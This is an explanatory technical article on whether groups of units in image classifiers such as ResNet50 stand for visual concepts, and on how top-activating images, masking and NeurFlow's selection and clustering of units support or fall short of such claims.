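# Testing whether a group of neurons in an image classifier stands for a concept: top-activating images and masking

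## What it means to say that a group of units stands for a concept

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "bee", "ant" and "daisy". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs how to compute these scores. It is hard to tell from a network's millions of numerical weights alone why it labelled a photograph "bee", so people need a way to describe the steps between the photograph and the scores. One family of methods sorts the network's internal parts into groups and names each group after a visual concept, such as "petals". Researchers usually check the name by showing the images that activate the group most strongly, and by switching the group off to see how far the score of the predicted class falls.

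Whether these checks succeed depends on what "the group stands for petals" means, and it can mean at least four things.

### From a photograph to a probability

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and a simple function then typically turns negative sums into zero. The results for one filter form a new grid, called a feature map or channel. Its values, called *activations*, are high where the image matched the filter's pattern. The next layer runs its filters over all of these maps at once, so its activations depend on larger regions of the photograph and on combinations of simpler patterns.

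ResNet50, a standard classifier with fifty layers, shows how the process ends. For a photograph of the usual input size, its last convolutional stage produces 2,048 channels, each a grid of 7 by 7 values. The network averages each grid into one number and passes the 2,048 averages to a linear layer. If $a_k$ is the average for channel $k$, the score for class $c$ is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, a_k$$

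where the weights $w_{c,k}$ and the constant $b_c$ come from training. This raw score is the *logit* of class $c$. The usual version of ResNet50 learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and so it computes 1,000 logits.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

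A class's probability depends on the logits of the competing classes as well as its own. Suppose there are only three classes, with logits of 6 for "bee", 4 for "fly" and 3 for "ant". The exponentials are about 403, 55 and 20, which gives "bee" a probability of 84%. If the "bee" logit drops to 4 and the other two stay the same, its probability falls to 42%. If all three logits drop by 2 instead, no probability changes, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels when each one is divided by their sum.

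### Units, exemplary images and masking

A *unit* is one neuron of a linear layer or one channel of a convolutional layer. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), a method that groups units and traces how the groups affect one another, uses "neuron" in this sense. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a broader definition, in which a unit can be any single number that a network computes from its input, including a weighted sum of many neurons. A channel produces a grid of values, so a researcher who wants one number per image has to take the largest value or the average.

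To study a unit, researchers run a collection of *probe images* through the classifier and record the unit's activation on each. The images with the highest activations are its *exemplary images*, which papers usually show in a small gallery beside the proposed name. In *masking*, the other basic tool, researchers replace the activations of chosen units, usually with zero, and let the rest of the network run as before. In the last stage of ResNet50, setting $a_k$ to zero removes the term $w_{c,k}\,a_k$ from the formula for the logit. A change in an earlier layer has to pass through all the later layers before it affects the logit.

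### Why researchers group units

A single unit often does not stand for one concept. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk et al., 2023) describes *polysemantic* units, which respond to several unrelated features. *PURE* (2024) reports a search for such units in the penultimate layer of three ResNet networks. For each unit, the search split the 100 images that activate it most into two clusters by visual similarity, then compared the distance between the clusters with the distances inside them. The top images for units 1929 and 1506, among others, fell into two distinct kinds.

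One explanation for why a single unit can stand for several concepts is that a layer has far fewer units than there are things worth distinguishing in photographs.

The opposite problem is that one concept can involve many units. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured this on AlexNet, an older convolutional classifier, using more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts. For each concept, they compared the best single unit in a layer with a learned weighted sum of all the layer's units. In the last convolutional layer, the weighted sum did at least as well at telling whether the concept occurred in an image for 88.1% of concepts, and at outlining the concept for 75.7%. On the first task, performance stopped improving at about 50 units for most categories of concept, but at about 15 for scenes. For outlining, 8 units were enough for materials and object parts, 16 for whole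 objects, and 128 for colours.

A weighted sum for "dog" can combine a unit for ears with a unit for fur, and it can also count a third unit's inactivity as evidence. Several units can therefore help to find dogs without any two of them responding to the same thing. Fong and Vedaldi also found units that were the best available for many concepts at once. In AlexNet's first layer, around 15% of the units were best for at least 20 concepts each on the outlining task. There were nearly eleven concepts for every unit in that layer, so a good deal of sharing was inevitable. A unit shared by several concepts is not always polysemantic. Unit 66 in the last convolutional layer responds to sheep, horses and cows, but it looks selective for the torso of a grazing animal, which is arguably a single feature.

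Cao and colleagues start from the premise that several units can capture the same visual feature, which is narrower than what the *Net2Vec* results establish. They also hypothesize that a network works with groups of units that share a feature, because one polysemantic unit is poor evidence that the feature is present. They use grouping to address both the spread of a feature across units and the mixing of features within a unit. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) and *DUNE* (2026) instead propose splitting a mixed unit into several cleaner ones. In *DUNE*, the parts add up exactly to the original activation, so later layers receive the same input as before. O'Mahony and colleagues look for weighted combinations of units, where each combination responds to one thing.

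Larger networks still have neurons that respond to a mix of concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers, a newer type of network, including vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. It identified neurons that recur, with similar activations, in separately trained models. In larger models, the recurring neurons responded more selectively to single concepts, while the rest became more mixed. The recurring neurons also made up a smaller share of the total, since models with ten times as many neurons had only about three to five times as many recurring ones. For the vision models, a language model, GPT-5.4, rated selectivity from each neuron's top 20 images, so that result covers only the strongest responses. Single neurons may still be more useful than the case for grouping suggests, at least in language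 models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate mixed activations.

### Bees and flowers

Cao and colleagues report that ResNet50 recognises bees partly by flowers. They found a group of units in the network whose exemplary images show pink petals, and when they masked this group, photographs that the network had wrongly labelled "bee" lost that label. They were following up *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023), which found that a different classifier, built on the image-and-text model CLIP, tends to label ants photographed with flowers as bees.

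### Four claims in one

Someone who looks at such a result and concludes that "the petal concept is real" may be making any of these claims:

- *Likeness*: the group's exemplary images share a visible feature.
- *Detection*: the group is active when the feature is present and inactive when it is absent.
- *Use*: the classifier relies on the group when it predicts the class.
- *Link*: the named feature, acting through the group, changes the prediction.

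Likeness can hold when detection fails. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 probe images contain petals, and a group's fifty exemplary images all show petals, so likeness holds. Detection fails in both directions because the units respond to strong pink, and the pinkest things in this collection happen to be flowers. The group is active on 150 images, but only 60 of them contain petals. The other 90 include umbrellas, a flamingo and a neon sign. The group is inactive on the remaining 140 images with petals, which are mostly of daisies and sunflowers.

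Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated each explanation of a language-model neuron as a claim that the neuron activates on "all and only" the text it describes. They tested 300 neurons whose explanations, written by GPT-4, had scored at least 0.8 in an earlier evaluation, where 1 means perfect agreement with the neuron's activations. On average, a neuron fired on only 64% of the test strings that fitted its explanation, and only half of the strings it fired on fitted the explanation. They illustrate how a bad explanation can score well with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "the years 2000 and 2001". The earlier evaluation used ten excerpts per neuron, five from its strongest activations and five chosen at random. The string "2001" is rare in ordinary text, so the random excerpts will almost never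 include it and the evaluation will miss the mistake.

A group can detect a concept without the network using that group for a given class. Suppose that a second group is active on all 200 images with petals and on none of the other 800. It sits in the last convolutional stage, and the network uses it to tell daisies from sunflowers, but the weights from its units to the "bee" logit are all zero. Masking the group on a photograph of a bee therefore leaves the "bee" logit unchanged. Claims about use need to name a class, because a group that matters a great deal for "daisy" may do nothing for "bee". Huang and colleagues draw the same distinction between concepts that a network merely encodes and concepts that it uses.

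Use without link is harder to spot. A third group is active on exactly the 200 images with petals, and masking it on photographs of bees on flowers lowers the "bee" logit by 3, so likeness, detection and use all hold. But the units respond to the soft green blur behind the flowers, which were all shot from close up. No other photograph in the collection has such a blur. Painting out the petals and leaving the background alone changes neither the group's activity nor the "bee" logit. The classifier relies on this group, but the group does not stand for petals.

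When the link holds, the same edit has a different result. Suppose painting out the petals lowers the group's activations and reduces the "bee" logit from 9 to 7. The researcher then runs the classifier on the edited photograph again, but holds the group's activations at their original values, and the logit is 8.8. This means 1.8 points of the 2-point drop passed through the group, and the remaining 0.2 reached the logit by some other route.

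Huang and colleagues tested a claim of this kind on language models. In one of their examples, a model correctly completes "The year after Y is" for any year Y. They replace a neuron's activation with its value on a prompt containing a different year, and check whether the answer changes to match that year. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested represented, in this causal sense, the concepts used to explain them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, sets a related standard: if a feature corresponds to a concept, raising or suppressing it should change the behaviour that goes with that concept.

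Of the four claims, a later one can hold without an earlier one. For example, a group of polysemantic units may be indispensable for predicting "bee" even if its exemplary images seem unrelated. Similarly, petals may change the prediction through a group that also responds to umbrellas, in which case the link claim holds without the detection claim.

### Which claim each check is meant to support

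The gallery of top-activating images is meant to support likeness and, through it, detection. If all the images that activate the group most strongly show petals, people naturally infer that the group detects petals. In one version of this test, human raters judge whether the name fits the top images. Oikarinen and colleagues call this perhaps the most common way to evaluate an explanation of a unit. *NeurFlow* defines a unit's "concept" as the set of image patches that activate it most, 50 by default. A word such as "petals" is a label that someone attaches to the set afterwards.

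Masking is meant to support the claim that the classifier uses the group. If the "bee" logit or probability falls when the group is masked, the classifier was relying on the group. Cao and colleagues also rank images by how far the logit falls when they mask a group, and show those with the largest drops. They reason that if the group represents petals, masking it should lower the logit most on images that contain petals. These images are meant to tie the group's effect on the prediction to the feature in its name, which brings the check closest to testing the link claim.

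## Choosing the images and the units

Researchers must first choose which images to run through the classifier and which of its thousands of units to study. These choices limit the later steps, because a group can include only the chosen units, and a gallery of top-activating images can show only features present in the chosen images.

### From photographs to patches

Cao and colleagues build a separate set of probe images for each class they study. For "bee", they take photographs from ImageNet's validation set that the classifier labels "bee", correctly or not. They cut patches from each photograph with a sliding window at 100%, 50% and 25% of its dimensions, moving the window by half its width each step. Each photograph yields 1 full-size patch, 9 half-size patches and 49 quarter-size patches. The set contains about 2,500 patches, which implies roughly 42 photographs.

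Small patches isolate simple features, such as a colour or an edge, while large ones keep objects whole. In a check of 50 classes, units in early layers often responded most to small patches, and units in later layers often responded most to large ones.

The patches overlap, so a point near the middle of a photograph falls inside nine of them: the full-size patch, four half-size ones and four quarter-size ones. If a unit responds to one spot in each photograph, its top 50 patches could come from as few as six photographs. Fifty patches showing petals would then be much weaker evidence than petals in 50 different photographs.

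Choosing photographs by their predicted label includes the classifier's mistakes, such as flowers with no bee, which helps show what caused them. It also biases the collection. If the classifier treats flowers as evidence for "bee", it will recognise a bee on a flower more readily than a bee on bare wood. Flowers will then be more common among the probe images than among photographs of bees in general, so petals will be more likely to appear in any unit's gallery, whatever the unit responds to.

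### Core concept neurons

Once the patches are ready, Cao and colleagues work backwards from the class logit, which is the first *target unit*. They find the units in the preceding layer that matter most to it, then treat each of those as a target.

Their definition of "matter" rests on the top patches. For a target unit $a$, the *neuron concept* is

$$\mathcal{V}_a = \{\, v \in \mathcal{D} \;:\; \phi_a(v) \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest activations of } a \,\}$$

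where $\mathcal{D}$ is the full set of patches, $\phi_a(v)$ is the activation of $a$ on patch $v$, and $k$ is the number of patches to keep. The default of 50 patches is the top 2% of the 2,500.

Now suppose that a researcher removes a set $S$ of units from the preceding layer and ranks the patches again. The new top $k$ patches form the *neuron concept with knockout*, written $\mathcal{V}_a^{\overline{S}}$. Cao and colleagues then work out what fraction of the original patches is still at the top, and call this fraction the loss:

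$$L(S) = \frac{\text{number of patches in both } \mathcal{V}_a \text{ and } \mathcal{V}_a^{\overline{S}}}{k}$$

If 12 of the original 50 patches remain after a knockout, the loss is 0.24. The *core concept neurons* of $a$ are the set with the lowest loss among all sets of at most $\tau$ units in the preceding layer. By default, $\tau$ is 16.

This definition depends only on which 50 patches activate the target most. If knocking out one unit halved the target's activation on every patch, the same 50 patches would still come top, so the unit would not matter by this definition.

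### The importance score

Nobody can find the core concept neurons by trying every set. The last stage of ResNet50 has 2,048 channels, and there are more than $10^{39}$ ways to choose 16 of them. Cao and colleagues instead give each unit $s_i$ in the preceding layer an importance score:

$$T(a, s_i, \mathcal{V}_a) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_a} \sum_{x,\,y} x \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y\left(\frac{n}{N}x\right)}{\partial x}$$

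For each top patch $v$, $x$ runs over the values in the feature map of $s_i$, and $y$ over the values in the feature map of the target $a$. The derivative $\partial y / \partial x$ measures how fast $y$ rises as $x$ rises. The formula averages this derivative over $N$ points, 50 by default, as $x$ increases in equal steps from near zero to its actual value, then multiplies the average by that value. This technique is called *integrated gradients*, and it estimates how much of $y$ is due to $x$ being at its actual value instead of at zero.

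One slope is not enough to estimate how much $y$ depends on $x$. Suppose that $y = \max(0,\ 2x - 3)$ and that $x$ is 4 on some patch, so $y$ is 5. The slope is 0 while $x$ is below 1.5 and 2 above that. Of the 50 slopes taken at equal steps from 0 up to $x = 4$, 32 equal 2, so the average is 1.28 and the score is $4 \times 1.28 = 5.12$. This is close to the 5 points that $y$ would lose if $x$ were zero, whereas the slope at $x = 4$ alone would give an estimate of $4 \times 2 = 8$.

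The calculation is exact for the class logit of ResNet50 because the slope is always the weight $w_{c,k}$. The score of channel $k$ on each patch is therefore $w_{c,k}\,a_k$, which is the term that masking removes.

Cao and colleagues keep the 16 units with the largest absolute scores. A negative score means that the unit lowers the target. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) selects units in the same way, with integrated gradients, but always uses the class logit as the target.

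### Testing the choice of units

The score is a shortcut, so it needs checking against the definition it stands in for. Cao and colleagues picked 50 target units from ten classes and compared the core concept neurons of each with 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer, using sets of 10, 30 and 50 units. In both ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, an older convolutional classifier, knocking out a random set left more of the original top patches in place, on average, than knocking out the core concept neurons. A few random sets left fewer in place, but by negligible margins.

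Doing better than chance is weak evidence for Cao and colleagues' claim that their sets are near-optimal. Ten units drawn at random from a layer of 2,048 will usually include none of the ten chosen ones, and with so many possible sets, 100 draws give little information about the best one.

Cao and colleagues also compared their method with a stronger baseline, an older method that ranks units by the size of the weights connecting them to the target. For 100 target units, they knocked out 16 units chosen by each method. Removing those chosen by their own method lowered the surviving fraction of top patches by a further 0.082 on ResNet50 (about four of 50 patches) and 0.013 on GoogLeNet (less than one patch). But the older method works only between directly connected layers, while integrated gradients can skip over several.

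They also tested whether larger scores go with larger changes. For ten target units, they knocked out 500 random sets of units and compared each set's total absolute score with the effect on the top patches. When the sets contained a single unit, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation, so the score is a rough guide in the weakest layers. The correlation also fell as the sets grew. One likely reason is that adding up scores ignores how units interact. For example, two units may each be dispensable while the other is present. Integrated gradients still did better on this test than most of the alternatives, and about as well as Gradient SHAP, a slower related method.

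The number of top patches, $k$, made little difference to which units were identified as core concept neurons. Cao and colleagues varied $k$ from 30 to 190 for 50 target units and counted how many of the 16 core concept neurons stayed the same as with $k = 50$. The lowest average was 14.0 for ResNet50 and 14.9 for GoogLeNet. Some of this stability is expected, because the top 190 patches include the top 50 and the patches always came from the same class. A stable list of units also does not show that the top 190 patches depict the same thing as the top 50.

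### Other ways to choose units

NeuronMCT, a method from Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, is the closest relative of NeurFlow's score. It estimates how much the classifier's output $\Phi$ would change if unit $j$ were set to zero:

$$c_j = \left| a_j \, \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a_j} \right|$$

This method uses only the slope at the unit's actual activation $a_j$, so it would give 8 instead of 5 in the example above. But it needs only one run of the classifier, whereas Khakzar and colleagues used 50 for integrated gradients. They proposed this method after finding a flaw in a different strategy, which selects the smallest set of units that preserves the output. To show the flaw, they built a procedure that follows this strategy but deliberately selects irrelevant units. About 69% of the units it selected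 in the classifier VGG-16 had been inactive on the image and became active only because the procedure had removed others. A set of units can therefore reproduce a prediction without having contributed to it.

In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) look for units that carry information about the class logit, in the sense of *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The ideal selection in a layer is the logit's *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of units such that, once their activations are known, the layer's other units add no information about the logit. Vu and colleagues' formal goal is for each layer's set to be informative about the set chosen in the next layer. They prove that each layer's set always contains the logit's Markov blanket in that layer, so they can search for the blanket directly.

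Finding the blanket exactly is impractical, so they use a statistical method called *knockoffs*, which creates an artificial copy of every unit. The copy's activations relate to those of the other units just as the real unit's do, but they add no information about the logit once the real activations are known. The method selects a unit if it is more strongly related to the logit than its copy is, by at least a set margin. It also uses the copies to estimate the share of false selections. If 20 units meet the margin, and one copy exceeds its unit by the same margin, the estimate is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%. For Inception-v3, a larger classifier, Vu and colleagues accepted an expected share of up to 40%.

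A unit can contribute to a logit without carrying information about it. Suppose that a unit adds 3 points to the "bee" logit on every probe image. Masking it lowers the logit by 3 points each time, but its activation doesn't help explain why the logit is higher on one image than on another, so its mutual information with the logit is zero. A unit can also be informative without being among the most active. In Inception-v3, Vu and colleagues found that unit 305 of one layer was not among the most active for "bee", but it distinguished photographs of a single bee from photographs that mainly showed flowers, because it was active on only one of the two kinds. Ranking units by their average activation would have missed it.

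The Markov blanket also leaves out redundant units, because one is enough when two carry the same information, and knockoffs have trouble choosing between highly correlated units. This is a drawback for a researcher who wants to find all the units that respond to petals.

*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) starts from a named concept instead of a class score. It takes its concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings that places the ImageNet classes under broader terms such as "mammal" and "animal". For each concept, it uses gradients to find the regions of a layer's feature maps that matter most to that concept. It then trains a linear classifier to tell these regions from the background and from the regions of other concepts.

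Each unit's score is its *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory of what one member adds to a team. Wang and colleagues keep a random selection of units intact and scramble the rest, then measure how much the concept classifier's output changes when they also keep the unit being scored. They average this change over many selections, so the score also reflects what a unit adds only in combination with others. In a test on locating objects in photographs, classifiers that used the 20 units with the highest Shapley values did better than those that used 20 units chosen by weight or at random.

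HINT works only for concepts in its hierarchy. It could look for "flower", which is above "daisy" in the hierarchy, but not for "petals", which are parts of a flower. Its scores are also better evidence that neurons detect a concept than that the classifier uses it.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) measures the effect of one unit on another directly, by setting the first unit to zero and recording how far activations in the next layer fall. It links two units only if the drop is large and the units also share enough of their top-activating images. The method requires shared images because one unit can strongly affect another that responds to something unrelated.

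### How far the methods agree

Cao and colleagues compared three of these methods on ten random classes, selecting the same number of units with each. They used the F1 score to measure agreement between methods and averaged it over all layers. Because the sets were the same size, the F1 score is the fraction of units that two sets share.

| Methods compared | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| NeuronMCT and NeurFlow | 0.72 | 0.79 |
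| NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| NeurFlow and NeuCEPT | 0.49 | 0.56 |

For two sets of 16 units, 0.72 would mean 11 or 12 shared units, and 0.49 would mean about 8. Two random sets of 16 from a layer of 1,024 units would usually share none, so even the lowest figure is far above chance.

Cao and colleagues point out that NeurFlow finds mostly the same units as NeuronMCT without looking directly for units that affect the output. This overlap is weaker support than it seems, because both methods multiply activations by slopes. For the class logit of ResNet50, the slope is constant and the two formulas give the same score apart from the sign. Khakzar and colleagues found a similar pattern in VGG-16, where the units chosen by NeuronMCT and by their own version of integrated gradients overlapped increasingly towards the final layers.

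NeurFlow and NeuCEPT can disagree without either being wrong, because NeurFlow selects units by how much they contribute and NeuCEPT by how much information they carry. Part of the gap may be noise, since knockoffs involve random draws. Vu and colleagues ran the procedure 50 times in their experiments to get steadier results. Whatever the cause, a researcher who switched from NeurFlow to NeuCEPT would replace about half of the selected units in ResNet50 before grouping any of them. Researchers who call a set of units "the network's petal units" therefore need to say how they selected them.

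### What is lost when all the images come from one class

Patches from a single class work well for testing claims about what the classifier uses, because the scores then reflect what matters when it predicts that class, such as "bee". They are a poor basis for claims about what a group of neurons detects. Photographs labelled "bee" would contain few pink objects other than petals, such as umbrellas or flamingos, so the invented group that responds to strong pink could easily be mistaken for a petal detector.

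A ranking also produces 50 top patches however weak the activations are. A unit that reaches an activation of 12 on flamingos might never exceed 1 on a bee patch, yet its top bee patches would look just as convincing. Polysemantic units are also easy to miss when all the images come from one class. Wang and colleagues, who used images from many classes, found a unit in the classifier VGG19 that contributed to both "bird" and "car". When they ran their "bird" classifier on photographs of cars, it responded to the wheels, which nobody would discover from photographs of birds.

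*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers want to know how well a unit matches a concept over all possible images, but they measure this on a finite set of probe images. The measurement is an unbiased estimate if the images are independent random draws from the whole population. Overlapping patches from about 42 photographs with one predicted label do not meet that condition. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that different probe datasets led to very different explanations.

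Single-class images also hide what suppresses a unit. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied units that are more active when some concept is absent. For each unit in ResNet50's last layer before classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. Random patches lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, while patches that had activated the unit least lowered it to 0.03.

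The same thing can happen with a class logit. Suppose a unit responds to the eyes of flies and lowers the "bee" logit. It will be inactive on nearly every bee patch, so its importance score, which has the unit's activation as a factor, will be close to zero. NeurFlow will leave the unit out, although it may be what stops the classifier from labelling flies as bees. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by also computing contributions to a class on images from other classes.

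Researchers can fix the problem with exemplary images by ranking activations over a broader collection. Kwon and colleagues do this when they choose their starting units. A unit qualifies if its activation on the image under study is in the top 1% of its activations across all images. A researcher using NeurFlow could keep the bee patches for the importance scores and still rank each selected unit's activations on images from every class before naming the unit. Cutting up all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would produce almost 3 million patches, but the uncut photographs would be enough to show whether a "petal" unit responds more strongly to flamingos.

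## Sorting the units into groups

Cao and colleagues next sort the core concept neurons of each target unit into groups that respond to the same visual feature. A polysemantic unit belongs in more than one group, so they sort image patches before units. They cluster each unit's top patches, then run a second round of clustering to merge similar clusters from different units. A unit belongs to every group that contains one of its clusters.

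### Two rounds of clustering

Cao and colleagues compare patches by the activations each one produces in a layer. They average each channel over its grid, so a layer with 2,048 channels gives every patch a vector of 2,048 numbers. Two patches count as similar if their vectors are close.

The first round uses *agglomerative clustering*, which starts with every patch in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until a chosen number remains. To choose that number, Cao and colleagues use the *silhouette score*. For one patch, let $d_{\text{own}}$ be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster, and $d_{\text{next}}$ its average distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

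$$s = \frac{d_{\text{next}} - d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{own}},\ d_{\text{next}})}$$

A patch's silhouette is near 1 if the patch is deep inside a compact, isolated cluster and near 0 if it is on the border between two clusters. The score of a clustering is the average silhouette over all patches. Cao and colleagues calculate this score for each number of clusters from two to a set maximum, and keep the number with the highest score.

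For the second round, Cao and colleagues average the vectors of the patches in each cluster and apply agglomerative clustering to these averages. Two units belong to the same group if a cluster from one is merged with a cluster from the other. The group's "concept" is the union of all the patches in the merged clusters. They do not say how they choose the number of groups in this round.

### An example with three units

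Suppose a layer has three units, A, B and C, and a researcher keeps the top four patches for each. Four of the patches show petals (P1 to P4) and four show wings (W1 to W4).

| Patch | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| P2 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| P3 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| P4 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| W1 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| W2 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| W3 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| W4 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The top patches of A are the four petals and those of C are the four wings. B is polysemantic, and its top patches are P1, P2, W1 and W2. Each row of the table is the vector of that patch. (In Cao and colleagues' formulas, the vectors for the first round come from the layer before the unit's own. The example uses one layer for both rounds to stay small.)

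The first round splits B's patches into petals and wings. P1 is 1.4 away from P2 and 12.4 away from the two wings on average, so its silhouette score is (12.4 − 1.4)/12.4, or 0.89. B's four patches average 0.88. The same round splits A's petals into P1 with P2 and P3 with P4, for an average score of 0.66, and splits C's wings the same way. Using three clusters would give every unit a lower score.

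The second round therefore starts with six clusters:

| Cluster | Average vector |
|---|---|
| A: P1, P2 | (8.5, 7.5, 0) |
| A: P3, P4 | (9.5, 3.5, 0) |
| B: P1, P2 | (8.5, 7.5, 0) |
| B: W1, W2 | (0, 7.5, 8.5) |
| C: W1, W2 | (0, 7.5, 8.5) |
| C: W3, W4 | (0, 3.5, 9.5) |

No two petal clusters are more than 4.1 apart, and every petal cluster is at least 12 from every wing cluster. If the researcher uses the silhouette score again, two groups score highest, at 0.79. The petal group contains A and B, and the wing group contains B and C.

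Unit B is correctly in both groups. But masking switches off whole units, so switching off the petal group also removes B's response to wings.

### Units with one meaning get split too

Unit A responds only to petals, yet the first round split its patches into two clusters. This happens to every unit, because Cao and colleagues never consider a single cluster. The silhouette score cannot be calculated for one cluster, since it depends on the distance to a second. The documentation for scikit-learn's widely used *silhouette_score* defines it only for two or more clusters. The search also has no minimum score. It starts from −1, the worst possible value, and accepts the best clustering, however poor.

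A high score would not prove that the clusters are real either. Fifty points spaced evenly along a line have no clusters, but splitting them in the middle gives a score of about 0.6, close to A's 0.66. Scores also tend to be lower when the vectors have thousands of numbers, so no fixed cut-off separates one meaning from two.

The second round can fix this problem, as it did for A, but that depends on the number of groups. With four groups instead of two, P3 and P4 would form a separate group, and A would seem to stand for two concepts, perhaps "deep pink petals" and "pale petals". So the number of clusters that NeurFlow finds for a unit is not evidence that the unit is polysemantic.

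A statistical test could check whether a unit's patches form only one cluster. *Covariance-based soft clustering of functional data based on the Wasserstein-Procrustes metric* (2022), a statistics paper, does this for its own data using the highest value of an adapted silhouette score. A researcher could similarly compare each unit's best score with the scores of simulated patches drawn from one continuous cloud, and split the unit only if its score is clearly higher.

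The algorithm also sets no minimum cluster size. Suppose 49 of a unit's top patches show petals and one shows a wing. The best clustering may put the wing patch in its own cluster, because the other 49 fit together so well without it. That single patch can bring the unit into the wing group, and masking the wing group would then switch off a petal unit.

### Distances depend on the whole layer

When NeurFlow compares two clusters, the channels of the units they came from hardly affect the distance between them. If the clusters' average vectors differ by 0.5 in each of 2,048 channels, the distance is 22.6. Raising the difference in one channel to 5 increases the distance by about 2%, to 23.2. NeurFlow therefore groups units whose top patches produce similar activations across the whole layer, even though the units may respond to different things.

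If one unit responds to petals and another to the soft green blur behind them, the two may have nearly the same top patches, because close-up photographs of flowers usually contain both. NeurFlow would then put them in one group by mistake, and the gallery would show flowers. It may also separate units that respond to the same feature. If two units respond to the same curved edge, but one has its top patches among daisies and the other among leaves, the other units in the layer may cause NeurFlow to put them in different groups.

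A single channel may respond to pinkness in both a petal and a bee's tongue. Comparing patches this way helps to tell them apart because it includes the other channels, and the method needs that information to separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit. However, the comparison cannot show which part of a patch made a given unit respond.

The members of a group need not be active together either. Cao and colleagues score how strongly a patch activates a group by dividing each unit's activation by its maximum over all patches, then taking the geometric mean. If four units are at 0.8 and a fifth is at 0.001, the score is 0.21. They found this too sensitive to a single inactive unit, so they calculate the score from only the five units closest to the group's centre.

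### How much likeness comes from the clustering

Clustering puts similar images together, so the images in a group's gallery are bound to look somewhat alike. Sixteen units with 50 top patches each give 800 entries, all drawn from about 2,500 overlapping patches of one class. Clustering almost any 800 patches of bee photographs would probably produce separate clusters of flowers, leaves and striped bodies.

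A researcher can measure this effect by drawing 16 units at random from the same layer, finding their top 50 patches, and applying the same two rounds of clustering. People who don't know which groups are random then judge whether the patches in each gallery share a visible feature. If they find one in 90% of the real groups and 85% of the random ones, the galleries provide little evidence about the core concept neurons in particular.

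Good galleries from random units would not show that the units are meaningless, because random units in a trained network still respond to real features. To measure how much similarity the clustering creates on its own, the researcher could replace each unit's top patches with 50 patches drawn at random. Cao and colleagues ran neither test.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ran the closest published test in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They grouped units that had large weights between them, or whose activations rose and fell together, and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. To measure how well a group's units fit together, they generated an image that activated the whole group as strongly as possible. If one image can activate every unit, the units probably respond to related features.

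In VGG-16, the real groups reached activations roughly 9% to 16% higher than random groups, depending on how Hod and colleagues formed the real ones. In a much smaller network trained on handwritten digits, groups based on activations scored about 13% lower than random groups. When they switched off the real groups, the damage was also no more class-specific than with random groups, and often less so. Real groups can reach higher activations than random ones, but the margin may be small even in a large classifier. Hod and colleagues did not use top-activating images to form their groups, so the result cannot show how NeurFlow's galleries would compare.

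### Factorising the activations

Other methods give each unit a weight in each group instead of deciding whether it is in or out. The "neuron groups" in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article on combining visualisation techniques, are an early example. The article's code, which uses the network-visualisation library Lucid, arranges one layer's activations on one photograph in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel. It then applies *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates the table as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers. One gives the strength of each group at each position, and the other gives the weight of each channel in each group.

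This method needs no labels, but the researcher sets the number of groups by hand. The examples use six groups for a photograph of a dog and a cat, and five for a photograph of flowers. Each set of groups applies to only one photograph, and another photograph of a flower may yield different groups.

CRAFT, a later method that also works without concept labels, factorises the activations of patches from many photographs, so its groups can describe a whole class. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues criticise CRAFT's fixed number of 25 concepts as arbitrary. They cut photographs into segments with an automatic tool, cluster the segments by their activations, and set the number of clusters to the average number of segments per photograph. Each cluster defines several directions in the layer's activations instead of one. A remainder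 covers what the clusters miss, so the contributions of all the parts add up exactly to the class logit.

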